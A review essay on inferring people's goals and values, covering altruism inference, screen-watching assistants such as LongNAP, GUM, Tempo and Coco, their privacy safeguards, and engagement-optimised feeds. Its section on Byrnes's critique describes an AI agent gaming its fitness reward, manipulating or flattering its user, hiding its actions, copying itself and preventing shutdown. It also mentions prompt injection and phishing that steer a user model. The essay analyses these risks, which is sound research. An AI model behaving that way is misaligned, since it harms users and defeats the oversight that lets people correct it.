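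It gets its data by asking people to compare options, and it was tested on the choice of train routes. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to sequences of actions. They don't rely on watching alone because a reward learned from behaviour may separate the best conduct from everything else but fail to rank the rest. In the cooking game, such a reward might identify the most generous way to play but be useless for comparing two players who each help a little.

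### Why people share

Even a perfect reward function for each player wouldn't explain why that player shared. Some may have been responding out of courtesy, since the other chef asked for help. Others may have hoped for a favour in return, or liked using the bridge, which in the original kitchen took fewer steps than cooking. Oliveira and colleagues didn't ask participants about their intentions. They paid everyone for taking part rather than for soups, so giving away an onion lowered a player's score but not their pay, and they note that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

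Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study when an observer can separate two of these motives, caring about the other person and liking the act itself. They give each person an intrinsic reward r, which is what the person wants for themselves, and an altruism level λ. The person then acts to maximise

R = r + λ × (average intrinsic reward of the others in the group)

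Someone with λ = 0 ignores other people's welfare, someone with λ = 1 gives it the same weight as their own, and someone with a negative λ wants other people to do badly.

Suppose Ana is cooking with her colleague Ben, and an onion from her is worth 2 to him once he has turned it into soup. At β = 1, she passes him the onion 73 percent of the time, so passing it must be worth 1 more to her than keeping it. She may care about Ben but dislike the interruption, enjoy passing onions and not care about him, or be somewhere in between. An observer who has only seen her cook with Ben can't tell which. Suppose she then cooks with Chen, who has no use for onions.

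| What moves Ana | Passing to Ben (worth 2 to him) | Passing to Chen (worth 0 to him) |
|---|---|---|
| r = −1, λ = 1 | −1 + 2 = 1, so 73% | −1 + 0 = −1, so 27% |
| r = 0, λ = 0.5 | 0 + 1 = 1, so 73% | 0 + 0 = 0, so 50% |
| r = 1, λ = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1, so 73% | 1 + 0 = 1, so 73% |

If Ana passes Chen an onion 27 percent of the time, she cares about Ben and finds passing a nuisance. The observer can solve the two equations, r + 2λ = 1 and r + 0λ = −1, for r and λ. A second partner who wanted onions as much as Ben would only repeat the first equation.

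The example assumes that the observer knows what an onion is worth to Ben, but in reality it would have to infer that too. Ana's choices with Ben would be the same if onions were worth 4 to him and she cared half as much. Ben's own behaviour rules out this explanation, since he would go to more trouble for an onion worth 4. This is why Villin and Dimitrakakis require the observer to see every person in at least two groups. If three people work in pairs, seeing all three pairs is enough. They prove that the observer can then determine everyone's altruism level exactly, and their intrinsic rewards up to a constant, provided the partners behave differently enough. If it sees only one group, the ambiguity from potential shaping remains even when it already knows how altruistic everyone is. Changing partners helps, as changing settings does, because it alters what is likely to follow from each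 action.

The cooking-game study lacks this variation. All its Round 1 players worked with the same program in the same kitchen, and the program always needed onions. Some rounds with a partner whose onions were right beside the stove would have helped to show whether people were responding to need.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their method on simulated people in randomly generated games. Each game had three players from a pool of four, so the observer could watch four groups. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the best version of the method had an error of 0.024 for altruism. With the same number of recordings from one group, the error was 0.352. A second version, which assumes that everyone follows the Boltzmann rule, had an error of 0.059 with one group, so a single group can be more informative in practice than the theory suggests. That version did worse in games with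 four players.

They also built a kitchen with three simulated chefs, two of whom work each shift. One is rewarded for cooking, one for delivering soup and one for both, and each is either indifferent to the others or slightly hostile. After inferring the chefs' rewards, the program replaced one of them with an artificial partner whose altruism the researchers could set to any level. With recordings from all three pairs, the partner behaved almost exactly like one given the chefs' true rewards. It could be helpful even though the program had never observed a helpful chef.

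An older method that learned from one pair did much worse. As the researchers raised the partner's intended altruism, the human stand-in's results never improved and sometimes declined. A program that is wrong about what Ben wants will pursue the wrong goal harder if it is made more altruistic toward him.

All the demonstrations came from simulated agents that obey the model's assumptions, so these results don't show that the method would work on people. The method also needs a full description of the game and sensible starting assumptions. When the prior over rewards was almost flat, its estimates of what the agents wanted were no better than guessing.

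A continuous record would at least supply the different groups, since Ana cooks with different people over a year. But the observer would also have to watch those people closely enough to learn what each wants, which the model assumes they already know about one another. The model also assumes that Ana is equally altruistic towards everyone. If she passes onions to Ben 73 percent of the time and to an equally needy Chen 27 percent of the time because she likes Ben better, no single altruism level fits her behaviour. An observer that assumed one might wrongly predict 50 percent for both.

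## Field studies of assistants that watch a person's screen

Much of what a kitchen camera misses about Ana, such as her inbox, calendar and bank balance, appears on her screen. Since 2025, researchers have tested programs that learn from recordings of people's everyday phone and computer use, over periods from a few days to a month. In these programs, a language model looks at screenshots and writes down what it infers in ordinary words, instead of fitting a reward function to a fixed list of features. Nobody has to list the possible goals beforehand, and the person can read the result and object to it. But nobody knows the right answer for certain, so the researchers have to rely on the judgement of another language model or of the person whose screen it was.

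The main studies come from overlapping groups of researchers at Stanford University. They range in ambition from predicting a person's next few actions, to inferring preferences and beliefs, to trying to infer life goals.

### Predicting the next few actions

In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) describe LongNAP, a program that predicts what a phone user will do next. Their data came from an older project that took a screenshot of each participant's phone every few seconds. They chose 20 participants who had used their phones for at least an hour every day during four weeks of March and April 2021. The recordings contain 1.9 million screenshots and cover about 1,800 hours.

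A screenshot shows only what was on the screen at one moment, so the researchers first had to work out what the person was doing. Their labelling tool drops pictures nearly identical to the previous one, splits the rest into short batches, and has a vision-language model describe each step in a sentence, such as "opened the banking app". The researchers report that this produced over 360,000 descriptions. In a separate test on three ten-minute computer sessions, descriptions made from pictures alone scored 0.60 out of 1 for similarity to human-written ones. Adding a log of clicks and keystrokes raised the score to 0.70, but the phone recordings have no such log. The researchers therefore compared LongNAP's predictions with an imperfect account of what people did.

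LongNAP predicts a person's next eight actions, which cover roughly two minutes, from their last 16. Suppose Ana has just opened an email from Ben with comments on her report. The program first writes a short guess about what is going on and uses it to search its memory, which holds past observations and the reasoning it wrote about them at the time. It might find a note that Ana puts off revisions and another that she usually splits the work with Ben. It then writes a fuller guess and predicts that she will open her messaging app and write to him.

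LongNAP trains on what Ana does next, so she never has to label anything or answer a question. Once she has acted, a second language model compares the prediction with what she did and scores it from 0 to 1. During training, LongNAP makes four attempts at each prediction. If they score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, the average is 0.3, and training makes the last attempt more likely and the others less likely. The program also saves the reasoning behind the best attempt in its memory.

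The researchers trained a separate copy of LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. LongNAP scored 0.38 on average. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, given examples from the person's past but no training, scored 0.27, and a copy of LongNAP's underlying model trained only to imitate the recorded actions scored 0.21. About 17.1 percent of LongNAP's predictions reached 0.5, the level at which the actions mostly match but some details or their order may differ. That figure rose to 25.9 percent when LongNAP was most confident, meaning that its repeated predictions for the same moment agreed closely.

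Predicting eight steps in a row is hard, and the improvement over the other methods looks real. The judge that scored the tests had also supplied the reward in training, so LongNAP could have learned to score well with that judge without predicting better. But two of the researchers also compared predictions and preferred LongNAP's 79 percent of the time. All the rival methods were language models too, so we don't know how well simple counting would do. It might do well for one participant, who used the phone almost entirely to fill in surveys. LongNAP scored 0.46 for this person, but Gemini scored 0.42 without any training on their data. Such training made much more difference for another participant, who looked at houses by day and social media by night (0.39 against 0.24).

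LongNAP's notes can sound like insight into character, as when one describes a user as a heavy procrastinator. But the reward depends only on the predicted actions, so a false note that improves predictions is still rewarded. Shaikh and colleagues leave the accuracy of this reasoning to future work. They also warn that a habitual procrastinator may not want a program that helps them procrastinate. This is a practical concern because they have released a demonstration assistant that carries out the actions LongNAP predicts. Such an assistant would help Alice, the simulated procrastinator who does her task on the ninth day, avoid it for the first eight.

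### From actions to preferences

A general user model, or GUM, is meant to describe a person as well as predict what they will do. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) build one from short statements, called propositions, about a person's behaviour, knowledge, beliefs and preferences. Each proposition has a confidence between 0 and 1.

In one example, a friend sends the user a wedding invitation. The Audit module first checks whether the user would want the program to record what is on the screen. It looks up what the GUM already contains about the user's sharing habits, then identifies what kind of information this is, whom it concerns and who would receive it. It should let the invitation through but block a banking password. The Propose module then writes propositions and its reasons for them. It assigns a confidence of 1.0 to the proposition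 that the user has an invitation, because the invitation is on the screen, but only 0.4 to the proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, because nobody has mentioned one.

Next, the Retrieve module searches for related propositions. It might find one that the user owns no formal clothes, inferred from visits to clothing sites, and another that the user has to budget, inferred from visits to a bank's site. The Revise module compares new propositions with old ones and rewrites them, raising its confidence where they agree and lowering it where they conflict. A later search for rental prices should raise its confidence that the user needs a suit. When the paper's first author received such an invitation, Gumbo, an assistant built on the GUM, found a place to rent a suit within budget.

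Gumbo also has to decide whether a suggestion is worth an interruption. Suppose showing a useful suggestion has a value of 5, showing a useless one has a value of −3, and withholding a useful one has a value of −2. If the suggestion has a 40 percent chance of being useful, the expected value is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2 for showing it and −0.4 × 2 = −0.8 for withholding it, so Gumbo should interrupt. Below 30 percent, it should withhold the suggestion. But the language model estimates all four numbers, including how much the user minds interruptions.

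Propositions also go out of date at different rates. The program gives each one a decay score α and multiplies its relevance in searches by exp(−2α × age in days). With α = 0.6, a proposition keeps 30 percent of its relevance after a day. With α = 0.1 it keeps 82 percent after a day but only about a quarter of 1 percent after a month. An assistant that used this formula for years would have trouble finding even lasting facts about Ana unless new evidence kept renewing them. (The paper is inconsistent here. It gives the fact that someone is a PhD student a score of 1.0 as an example of slow decay, but under the formula that fact would fade fastest.)

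In one test, 18 people each fed their last 200 emails into a GUM and judged ten of the propositions it produced. On average they marked 76 percent as accurate, including every proposition to which the GUM had given its highest confidence rating. Versions of the program without retrieval, or without both retrieval and revision, scored 73 and 74 percent, so accuracy barely distinguishes a good user model from a crude one. This is because, as Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge, a program can always be right by stating the obvious, for instance that someone is using their computer. But in direct comparisons, people preferred the full system's propositions about 62 percent of the time.

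The researchers also describe the confidence scores as well calibrated, meaning that propositions with a confidence of 0.7 should turn out true about 70 percent of the time. They measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. A confidence of 0.7 contributes 0.09 if the proposition is true and 0.49 if it is false, so lower scores are better. The GUM scored 0.17 on email, only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 it would have received by giving every proposition a confidence of 0.76.

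In a second study, five people let Gumbo watch their screens for five days. They marked 79 percent of the propositions they reviewed as accurate, but Gumbo's confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a program gets by always answering 0.5. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true propositions. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but it means that a confidence of 0.4 does not correspond to a 40 percent chance of being true. Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions as strong or excellent. About a fifth were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out.

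Some of the propositions in the screen study were about much more than tastes. One was that a participant was unhappy with their job, and another was that a participant put messages from their advisor before everyone else's. The participants marked both as correct. The second could describe a preference, a career ambition or a rule about answering one's supervisor promptly, and which one it is would affect what an assistant should do if the advisor wrote during a family dinner. A GUM puts no structure on its propositions, so nothing in its design requires it to distinguish between the three.

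### Inferring life goals and asking about them

*The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a workshop report from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, concludes that current user models capture recent behaviour well but not long-term intentions. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap with Tempo, which sorts on-screen activity into four levels. The highest level is named after what the psychologist Robert Emmons called "personal strivings", the goals people keep returning to throughout their lives.

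| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | One step on the screen | Reading a footballer's biography |
| Action | Steps with one immediate aim | Following up a chat about football |
| Activity | Actions that recur and share a motive | Coping with homesickness through food, music, news and family messages |
| Striving | A long-term pursuit behind several activities | Keeping up family and cultural ties while living abroad |

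Each level takes the one below it as input. The language model has to add more interpretation at higher levels, because the same behaviour can have different explanations. For example, someone who orders familiar food may be homesick or just hungry.

Sapkota and colleagues don't expect the program to settle such questions by watching. They imagine someone who compares the cost of living in another city and texts a partner about its schools. This person may want a stable home for a growing family or may want to leave a place where they no longer feel they belong. The identifiability proofs support their argument that more data or a better model can't always tell these motives apart, and that a program working alone therefore has to pick one and impose it.

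Tempo therefore uses people's input both before and after it watches them. Beforehand, they answer twelve questions about their roles, routines, worries and priorities. Afterwards, they can rewrite, delete or merge strivings, or move an activity from one striving to another. For example, the paper's first author found that Tempo had mistaken messages about research paperwork for an effort to build professional connections. When the author deleted that activity, Tempo reassigned the messages and combined two strivings into one.

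The program's code blocks any later update that would change what the user has edited, and Sapkota and colleagues want the person to have the final say over how the system describes them. Giving people that authority is reasonable, but they can still be wrong about themselves. One participant could tell that a goal was wrong but didn't know the right one, and wanted a few alternatives to choose from. Corrections can also become outdated. If Ana rewrites a striving in January and her priorities change by June, Tempo will keep her January wording until she edits it again. The researchers suggest that future versions prompt people to revisit old strivings.

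Participants installed Tempo on their own laptops for a week-long test. Of the 19 people recruited, 14 finished with enough data. They rated each striving from −3 to 3. The accuracy ratings averaged 1.25, and 80 percent were 1 or higher. Participants found some of the strivings uncannily personal, and one said the strivings seemed to come from someone who knew them.

The median participant's week of observation produced 1,498 usable screenshots, which is only about three hours of active use at the researchers' rate of about 500 per hour. The program also had the questionnaire, which asks what matters most to the person in work, relationships, health and three other areas of life. The questionnaire doesn't ask for goals, but the answers must come close to stating them. One participant noticed that, for some strivings, the program had read too much into ordinary actions because of that participant's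 answers.

To find out what each part contributed, the researchers ran two reduced versions on the same screenshots, one without the questionnaire answers and one without either the answers or the lower levels of the hierarchy. As with the GUM, people found most statements accurate whichever version produced them. For both reduced versions, 79 percent of the accuracy ratings were positive, almost the same as for the full system. The questionnaire raised the overall quality ratings of individual strivings by 0.29 points (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.57), and the hierarchy raised ratings of the whole set by 0.72 points (0.10 to 1.34). Because the study had only 14 participants, either effect could be substantial or close to zero.

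The question closest to values was whether the set reflected what mattered to the participant and not just what they did. Full Tempo averaged 0.57, which is closer to neutral than to agreement. The version without the questionnaire averaged 0.79, and the version without either part averaged 0.07. This is some evidence that organising behaviour into levels helps to identify motives, but weak evidence that Tempo has identified them.

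With the four levels, 93 percent of participants agreed that they could understand why the system had generated each goal, compared with 43 percent when they had only the screenshots. The two displays contained strivings from different versions of Tempo, so differences in the strivings may explain some of the gap. Participants also tried the editing tools, but only once, at the end of the week, so the study couldn't test whether corrections improve the next round of inferences, which is the main promise of correction.

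### Whether agreement is evidence

Suppose Ana agrees with Tempo's statement that she is trying to make a name for herself outside her job. How strongly her agreement supports the statement depends on how often she would agree if it were false. Say an observer starts out thinking the statement is equally likely to be true or false, and Ana accepts 90 percent of true statements of this kind. If she accepts only 10 percent of false ones, her agreement raises the probability that the statement is true to 90 percent. If she accepts 60 percent of false ones, perhaps because they are vague and flattering, the probability rises only to 60 percent.

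The GUM and Tempo studies measured how often people accept what a program infers about them, but not how often they accept something false. People tend to accept vague personality descriptions as uniquely their own, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Some of the GUM's accurate propositions would fit almost anyone, such as that a participant values their privacy or knows that investments can lose money. One participant in the email study recommended the propositions as a replacement for zodiac signs. Sapkota and colleagues raise this problem and report that several people accepted strivings without looking at the evidence because they found the strivings validating.

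A fairly easy test would be to mix in statements that the program had written about other participants. If Ana accepted half of a stranger's strivings, her accepting 80 percent of her own would be much weaker evidence that the program had understood her. The researchers could also ask her to write down her goals before she sees the program's version, since its wording may influence hers. One Tempo participant said that a reduced version described them in terms they would never have used about themselves but should consider using in future. The program may have found a goal this person had never put into words, or it may have supplied a new one. Researchers can't tell which from a rating collected a few minutes later, and by the following year the striving may have become true because the person read it.

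Participants' agreement is better evidence for plain facts than for motives. People know whether they work for a certain company, and one Tempo participant readily rejected the claim that they were changing careers to become a software engineer. For motives, it would help to test whether an inferred goal predicts behaviour. If Ana wants to make a name for herself outside her job, she should sometimes give up a free evening for it. LongNAP's method of waiting to see what happens could check that without asking her.

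### What people say and do before they read an inference

*GUIDE*, a test for AI models, avoids some of this difficulty because its participants described their own thoughts before any model did. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 54 novices to think aloud while working with ten programs, such as Photoshop and Excel, and made 120 recordings totalling 67.5 hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the narration and video to label what each person was doing, what they wanted and whether they needed help, and people checked the labels. Eight models then had to answer the same questions from 32 still frames per clip, without the sound.

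| Question | Best score from pictures | Best score with added context |
|---|---|---|
| Which of nine states is the user in, such as exploring or frustrated? | 45% | 46% |
| What is the user's immediate aim? (four options) | 71% | 73% |
| Does the user need help? | 70% | 88% |
| What kind of help? (four options) | 55% | 83% |

When asked whether the person needed help, only one of the eight models did better than a program that always answered yes, which would have been right 66 percent of the time. The models tended to classify frustration as purposeful work. Someone who keeps undoing a change may be stuck or refining a design, and the two look much alike on the screen.

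Context made a large difference to the two questions about help. For these, the models received both the user's state and their aim, whereas in the first two rows of the table the context was the previous or current state. The weakest model gained the most, rising from 24 to 74 percent on what kind of help to offer. The best model rose from 55 to 83 percent.

But the added context was the correct answers to the earlier questions, and those answers came largely from narration that the models weren't given. Once a model is told that someone is frustrated and trying to line up two pictures, it has little left to infer. Ana doesn't narrate her work, so her assistant would have to infer her state, and the best model identified users' states correctly less than half the time. Current models would probably do better than those tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. *ProAgentBench* (2026) tests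 similar decisions about when to offer help, using snapshots from real computer use.

A person's response to an offer of help is another kind of evidence. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an assistant called Coco. A small model on the user's own machine watches the screen, keeps propositions about the user, as a GUM does, and decides whether to offer help. Coco treats the decision to offer help as right if the user accepts and wrong if the user dismisses the offer. It also searches its records for moments when it offered no help but the user later got stuck or asked an AI for help. When the computer is idle, Coco rewrites its own instructions to reflect these lessons.

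During one author's week with Coco, the program first learned to offer help when a "TODO" was visible. By the fifth day, it offered help when the author was filling in a "TODO" but not when they were only scrolling past one. By the seventh, it also kept quiet while the author was inserting material they had already checked. These preferences are narrow but specific enough that the author's response to the next offer could show them to be wrong.

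Ten other people used Coco for a week, and its score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The score is an F1 measure, calculated as twice the number of accepted offers, divided by the sum of twice the accepted offers, the rejected offers and the missed chances to help. With five of each, it is 10/(10 + 5 + 5) = 0.5. The study counted a missed chance only when the user asked Coco for help. If a user with five of each stopped asking, the score would rise to 0.67 even if Coco had learned nothing. The study had no comparison group using a version that didn't adapt, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from Coco and how much from people getting used to it. However, six of the ten received no helpful offers on the first day, and all six received some later.

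### Products that remember the screen

OpenAI already offers a simpler form of this observation. OpenAI's *Chronicle* documents an optional preview feature that builds memories for Codex, the company's coding assistant, from what has recently been on the user's screen. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex can remember stable preferences, recurring workflows and project conventions, so people don't have to explain them again in every conversation. In August 2026 the company launched Computer History for ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* explains that it logs clicks, keystrokes and switches between apps on a Mac to build a memory that ChatGPT can search. The feature is off by default, according to the OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* (2026).

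Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes how its Gemini model retrieves information about a user's preferences from sources such as emails and photos instead of watching the screen. The documented purpose of all these features is to supply useful background for a request, a much more modest aim than working out what someone wants from life.

### Privacy

An assistant that watches a screen has to read what is there before it can judge whether it should have read it. Systems differ a good deal in where they do this reading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* reports that Chronicle's screenshots go to OpenAI's servers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now watches your screen to remember what you're working on* reports that the company deletes the recordings after six hours.

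| System | Where a model reads the screen | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GUM | The researchers' own servers | Audit module; users can edit or delete propositions |
| LongNAP | Secure research servers and an approved Google cloud service | Ethics approval; no release of the recordings to outside companies for training |
| Tempo | A Google cloud service, under a contract that bars training on the data | Local deletion of pictures with card numbers and the like; an audit; a list of excluded apps |
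| Coco | The user's own computer | Screen data and memory stay on the machine |
| Chronicle | OpenAI's servers | Deletion of recordings; a pause button |

Processing screenshots locally keeps them from being sent to a company, but the records left on the machine may be more revealing than the screenshots. Both of OpenAI's features store their text files without encryption. Tempo's hierarchy condenses weeks of behaviour into a description of what someone is trying to do with their life, and Sapkota and colleagues recommend protecting it as carefully as a password.

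Filters catch only some of what people would rather keep private. In the GUM email study, participants flagged 7 of 180 propositions, or about 4 percent, as violations of their privacy. The sample is small, but at that rate an assistant that stored 100 propositions a day would produce about four violations daily. The study didn't report how much harmless or useful material the filter removed. A strict filter can remove useful material, such as the visits to a bank's website that partly informed the suggestion about renting a suit.

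The Audit module uses a person's behaviour to infer what it may record, and its mistakes show how this can fail. One participant in the screen study had discussed sensitive topics with other people, and the module inferred that it could record those topics too. But telling a friend something doesn't give a machine permission to store it. The participant wanted the program to follow stricter standards than their behaviour implied, and wanted to be able to inspect the filter's decisions.

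Ana's screen also shows other people's private information. If Ben writes to her about his divorce, her assistant reads the message without his consent. One participant in the email study was surprised to find friends mentioned by name. Other people can also influence what an assistant infers about its owner. A GUM read a phishing email and inferred, with fairly high confidence, that the recipient was interested in its subject. Someone could deliberately use this to change an assistant's model of what its owner wants. OpenAI also warns that Chronicle increases the risk of prompt injection, in which text on the screen contains hidden instructions for the AI.

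These concerns affect who takes part in the research. All five participants in the GUM screen study knew the researchers directly or through a mutual acquaintance, and one said they would never have installed the system without that trust. Tempo's participants were already comfortable with AI tools and agreed to a week of recording. People with more to hide or more to fear from a leak are probably missing from both samples, and their screens may be harder to interpret.

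Those who did agree didn't always behave as usual. One Tempo participant worked harder than normal, another resisted distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp altogether. A program that watches them will infer the goals they wanted to show it. For some participants the effect wore off within days, which should make the record closer to their usual behaviour. But someone who has forgotten about the program, as one Tempo participant had, won't remember to pause it before meetings or when looking at sensitive material, as OpenAI advises for Chronicle. Tempo has a pause button for the same purpose.

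## Agents rewarded by the people they observe

Coco, the assistant that learns when to offer help, counts an offer as right if the user accepts it. It could get more acceptances by making better offers, or by making them when Ana is too tired to refuse. A program that only watches her can't do either, because it takes no actions that could affect her. Once an agent is rewarded for how she reacts to its actions, it can raise its score by changing her reactions, which makes her behaviour weaker evidence of what she originally wanted.

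### Rewards from measured signals

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), the reinforcement learning pioneers Silver and Sutton argued that AI systems are running out of useful things to learn from data that people have produced. They want agents to learn mainly from their own experience, in a single stream that lasts for the agent's whole existence. A health agent, for example, could follow someone's sleep, activity and diet through a wearable device for months, and recommend things that are unpleasant now but beneficial later.

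Their biggest change is to the reward. People usually train a language model by rating its answers before anyone has acted on them. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and object that it prevents an agent from discovering strategies that the rater doesn't appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who has eaten the cake rather than someone who has only read the recipe. Other possible grounded rewards include exam results, resting heart rate, sales and the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

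No single measurement captures a goal such as getting fit, so one proposed scheme has two levels. A neural network combines many signals into one reward, which the agent learns to maximise by trial and error. Meanwhile, the user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the network combines the signals.

Say Ana asks for help with her fitness, and the network begins by awarding one point for every thousand steps and one for every hour of sleep. Running before dawn gives her 10,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep a day, which is worth 15 points. Walking at lunchtime gives her 6,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep, worth 14, so the agent recommends running. She reports that she is exhausted, and the upper level doubles the points for sleep. Running is now worth 20 and walking 22, so the agent recommends walking instead. Like IRL, the scheme infers a reward function from how a person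 reacts, but it needs only occasional feedback from Ana because the agent learns the rest from the step counter and the sleep tracker.

Silver and Sutton give several reasons why such agents could be safer than fixed systems. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. People could also correct a bad reward function gradually, as they do when they see someone gaming the goals they have set. If an agent's goal were to make paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself. Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

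### How an agent could game the feedback

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to make reinforcement learning agents care about people, agrees that powerful AI will probably take this form. But he argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the reward scheme would fail.

The agent gets points for the steps that Ana's tracker records, so it could take the tracker from her and strap it to a paint shaker. A record of 30,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep would be worth 46 points under the corrected weights. The agent could also drug her, if the tracker counted sedation as sleep.

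Ana would object, and her feedback would lower the reward for steps. But her feedback is also a measurement. If the agent earns more when she seems happy and less when she seems distressed, it can gain by improving her life, but also by pressuring her into good ratings or changing her so that she complains less. Byrnes gives violent examples, such as an agent that forces its user to exercise forever and prevents them from switching it off. Flattery would be a milder way to manipulate her feedback.

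The two-level scheme may not avoid this, even though the lower level earns points for steps and sleep rather than praise. Byrnes finds the published description vague, but reads it as a way of choosing weights for perhaps a hundred signals. If a capable agent could game the reward under every possible set of weights, a better way of choosing them wouldn't help. The lower level may also have a reason to hide what it does. If it earns 46 points a day from the paint shaker, it will lose many of them if Ana finds out and her feedback changes the weights. An agent that plans ahead using its current reward therefore has a reason to keep her from finding out.

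Even an agent that inferred Ana's wants perfectly might still not act on them, which is a further problem for the hope that it would respond to people's distress. Byrnes imagines watching someone queue for ice cream. The observer learns that this person wants ice cream and that queueing is a way to get it, but doesn't thereby come to want the person to have it. Similarly, a hunter can work out what an animal wants without caring whether the animal gets it. Most people do care about others, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives, and language models pick up some of the same conduct by imitating human text. An agent that learned only from rewards of the proposed kind would have neither the social drives nor the imitated conduct.

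Developers normally deal with bad behaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the training, and trying again. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for a while and then fail abruptly. An agent that plans well enough will expect to be corrected and prepare for it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing until nobody can stop it. Many reinforcement learning agents also choose between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which training corrects only after the agent has carried out a plan. That is too late if the agent has already copied itself onto other computers or rewritten its own reward.

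One remedy is to reward only short-term results, such as Ana's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes accepts that this might remove the motive for elaborate schemes, but it would also remove the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive.

Much of the disagreement is about when agents will be able to stop their rewards from being corrected. In the paperclip example, people notice the problem and the reward changes in time. Byrnes expects agents to become able to prevent that, and tests on weaker agents can't rule it out. But the claim that every set of weights is dangerous relies on examples in which the agent can drug, rob or threaten its user. A fitness app that can only send messages has far fewer ways to cheat. The objection is therefore much stronger against the superhuman agents that Silver and Sutton hope for than against the first agents people are likely to build.

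In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggested that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would adjust when people showed distress. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replied that the hard part is writing a reward function that produces such a goal. He thinks one probably exists but nobody has found it. A reader of Byrnes's post wondered whether companies will have to solve reward gaming anyway to build extremely capable systems. Byrnes expected ordinary corrections to fix the dishonesty of language models like OpenAI's o3, but said the dispute is about future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part.

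### What feeds learn from engagement

The programs that rank social media posts already learn by recording what each user does, choosing what to show next and adjusting to the response. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that such a program can make users worse off even if its owners care only about users' happiness.

Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a considered side. After each post, the impulsive side takes control with probability p and scrolls on without reflection. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay. Its interest survives each post with probability q. While it is interested, a post is worth v to it on average, and every post costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. Once it loses interest, the person gains nothing from further posts but stays until the impulsive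 side lets go. On average, this gives:

Posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time when Ana is interested, and the second covers the time when she can't stop. If the net benefit would be negative, she stays away altogether. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results look like this:

| Feed | p | q | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
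|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A session of ten posts can therefore mean that Ana gained 10 or that she gained nothing, and a program that records only the length of her visits can't distinguish the two cases. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how hard its feed is to put down, maximising session length always leaves the user with exactly zero benefit. Engagement would rise steadily until Ana suddenly left.

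In practice, posts that are hard to put down are often more enjoyable too. If v = 2 + 0.8p, Ana benefits most at p = 0.5, where she views 6 posts and gains 6. Her sessions are longest at about p = 0.9, where she views 13 or 14 posts and gains nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her benefit only up to p = 0.5. From there to about p = 0.9, her sessions get longer while her benefit falls.

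The model treats the considered side's wishes as what the person really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no record of behaviour can supply this kind of normative assumption. The assumption seems right for someone who eats a whole bowl of crisps at a party and regrets it, but less obviously right for someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos and later feels they should have been reading.

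The model also contains no data about real users. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 Twitter users in the United States to find out whether people's considered wishes differ from their engagement (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). Twitter's ranking program predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the program would have shown each participant. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants read both sets in a random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

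The tweets the program chose expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations), and more partisanship and hostility towards the other political side (0.24 each). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Participants felt worse about the other side after reading the tweets the program chose, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Yet users also wanted to see the tweets the program chose slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted the program's choices less only when the tweets were political, by 0.18 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues mention that the ranking program made people spend more time on the site in Twitter's own experiments. So engagement was a weak guide to what people wanted in general and a misleading one for political tweets. This failure is more limited than the worst case in the model.

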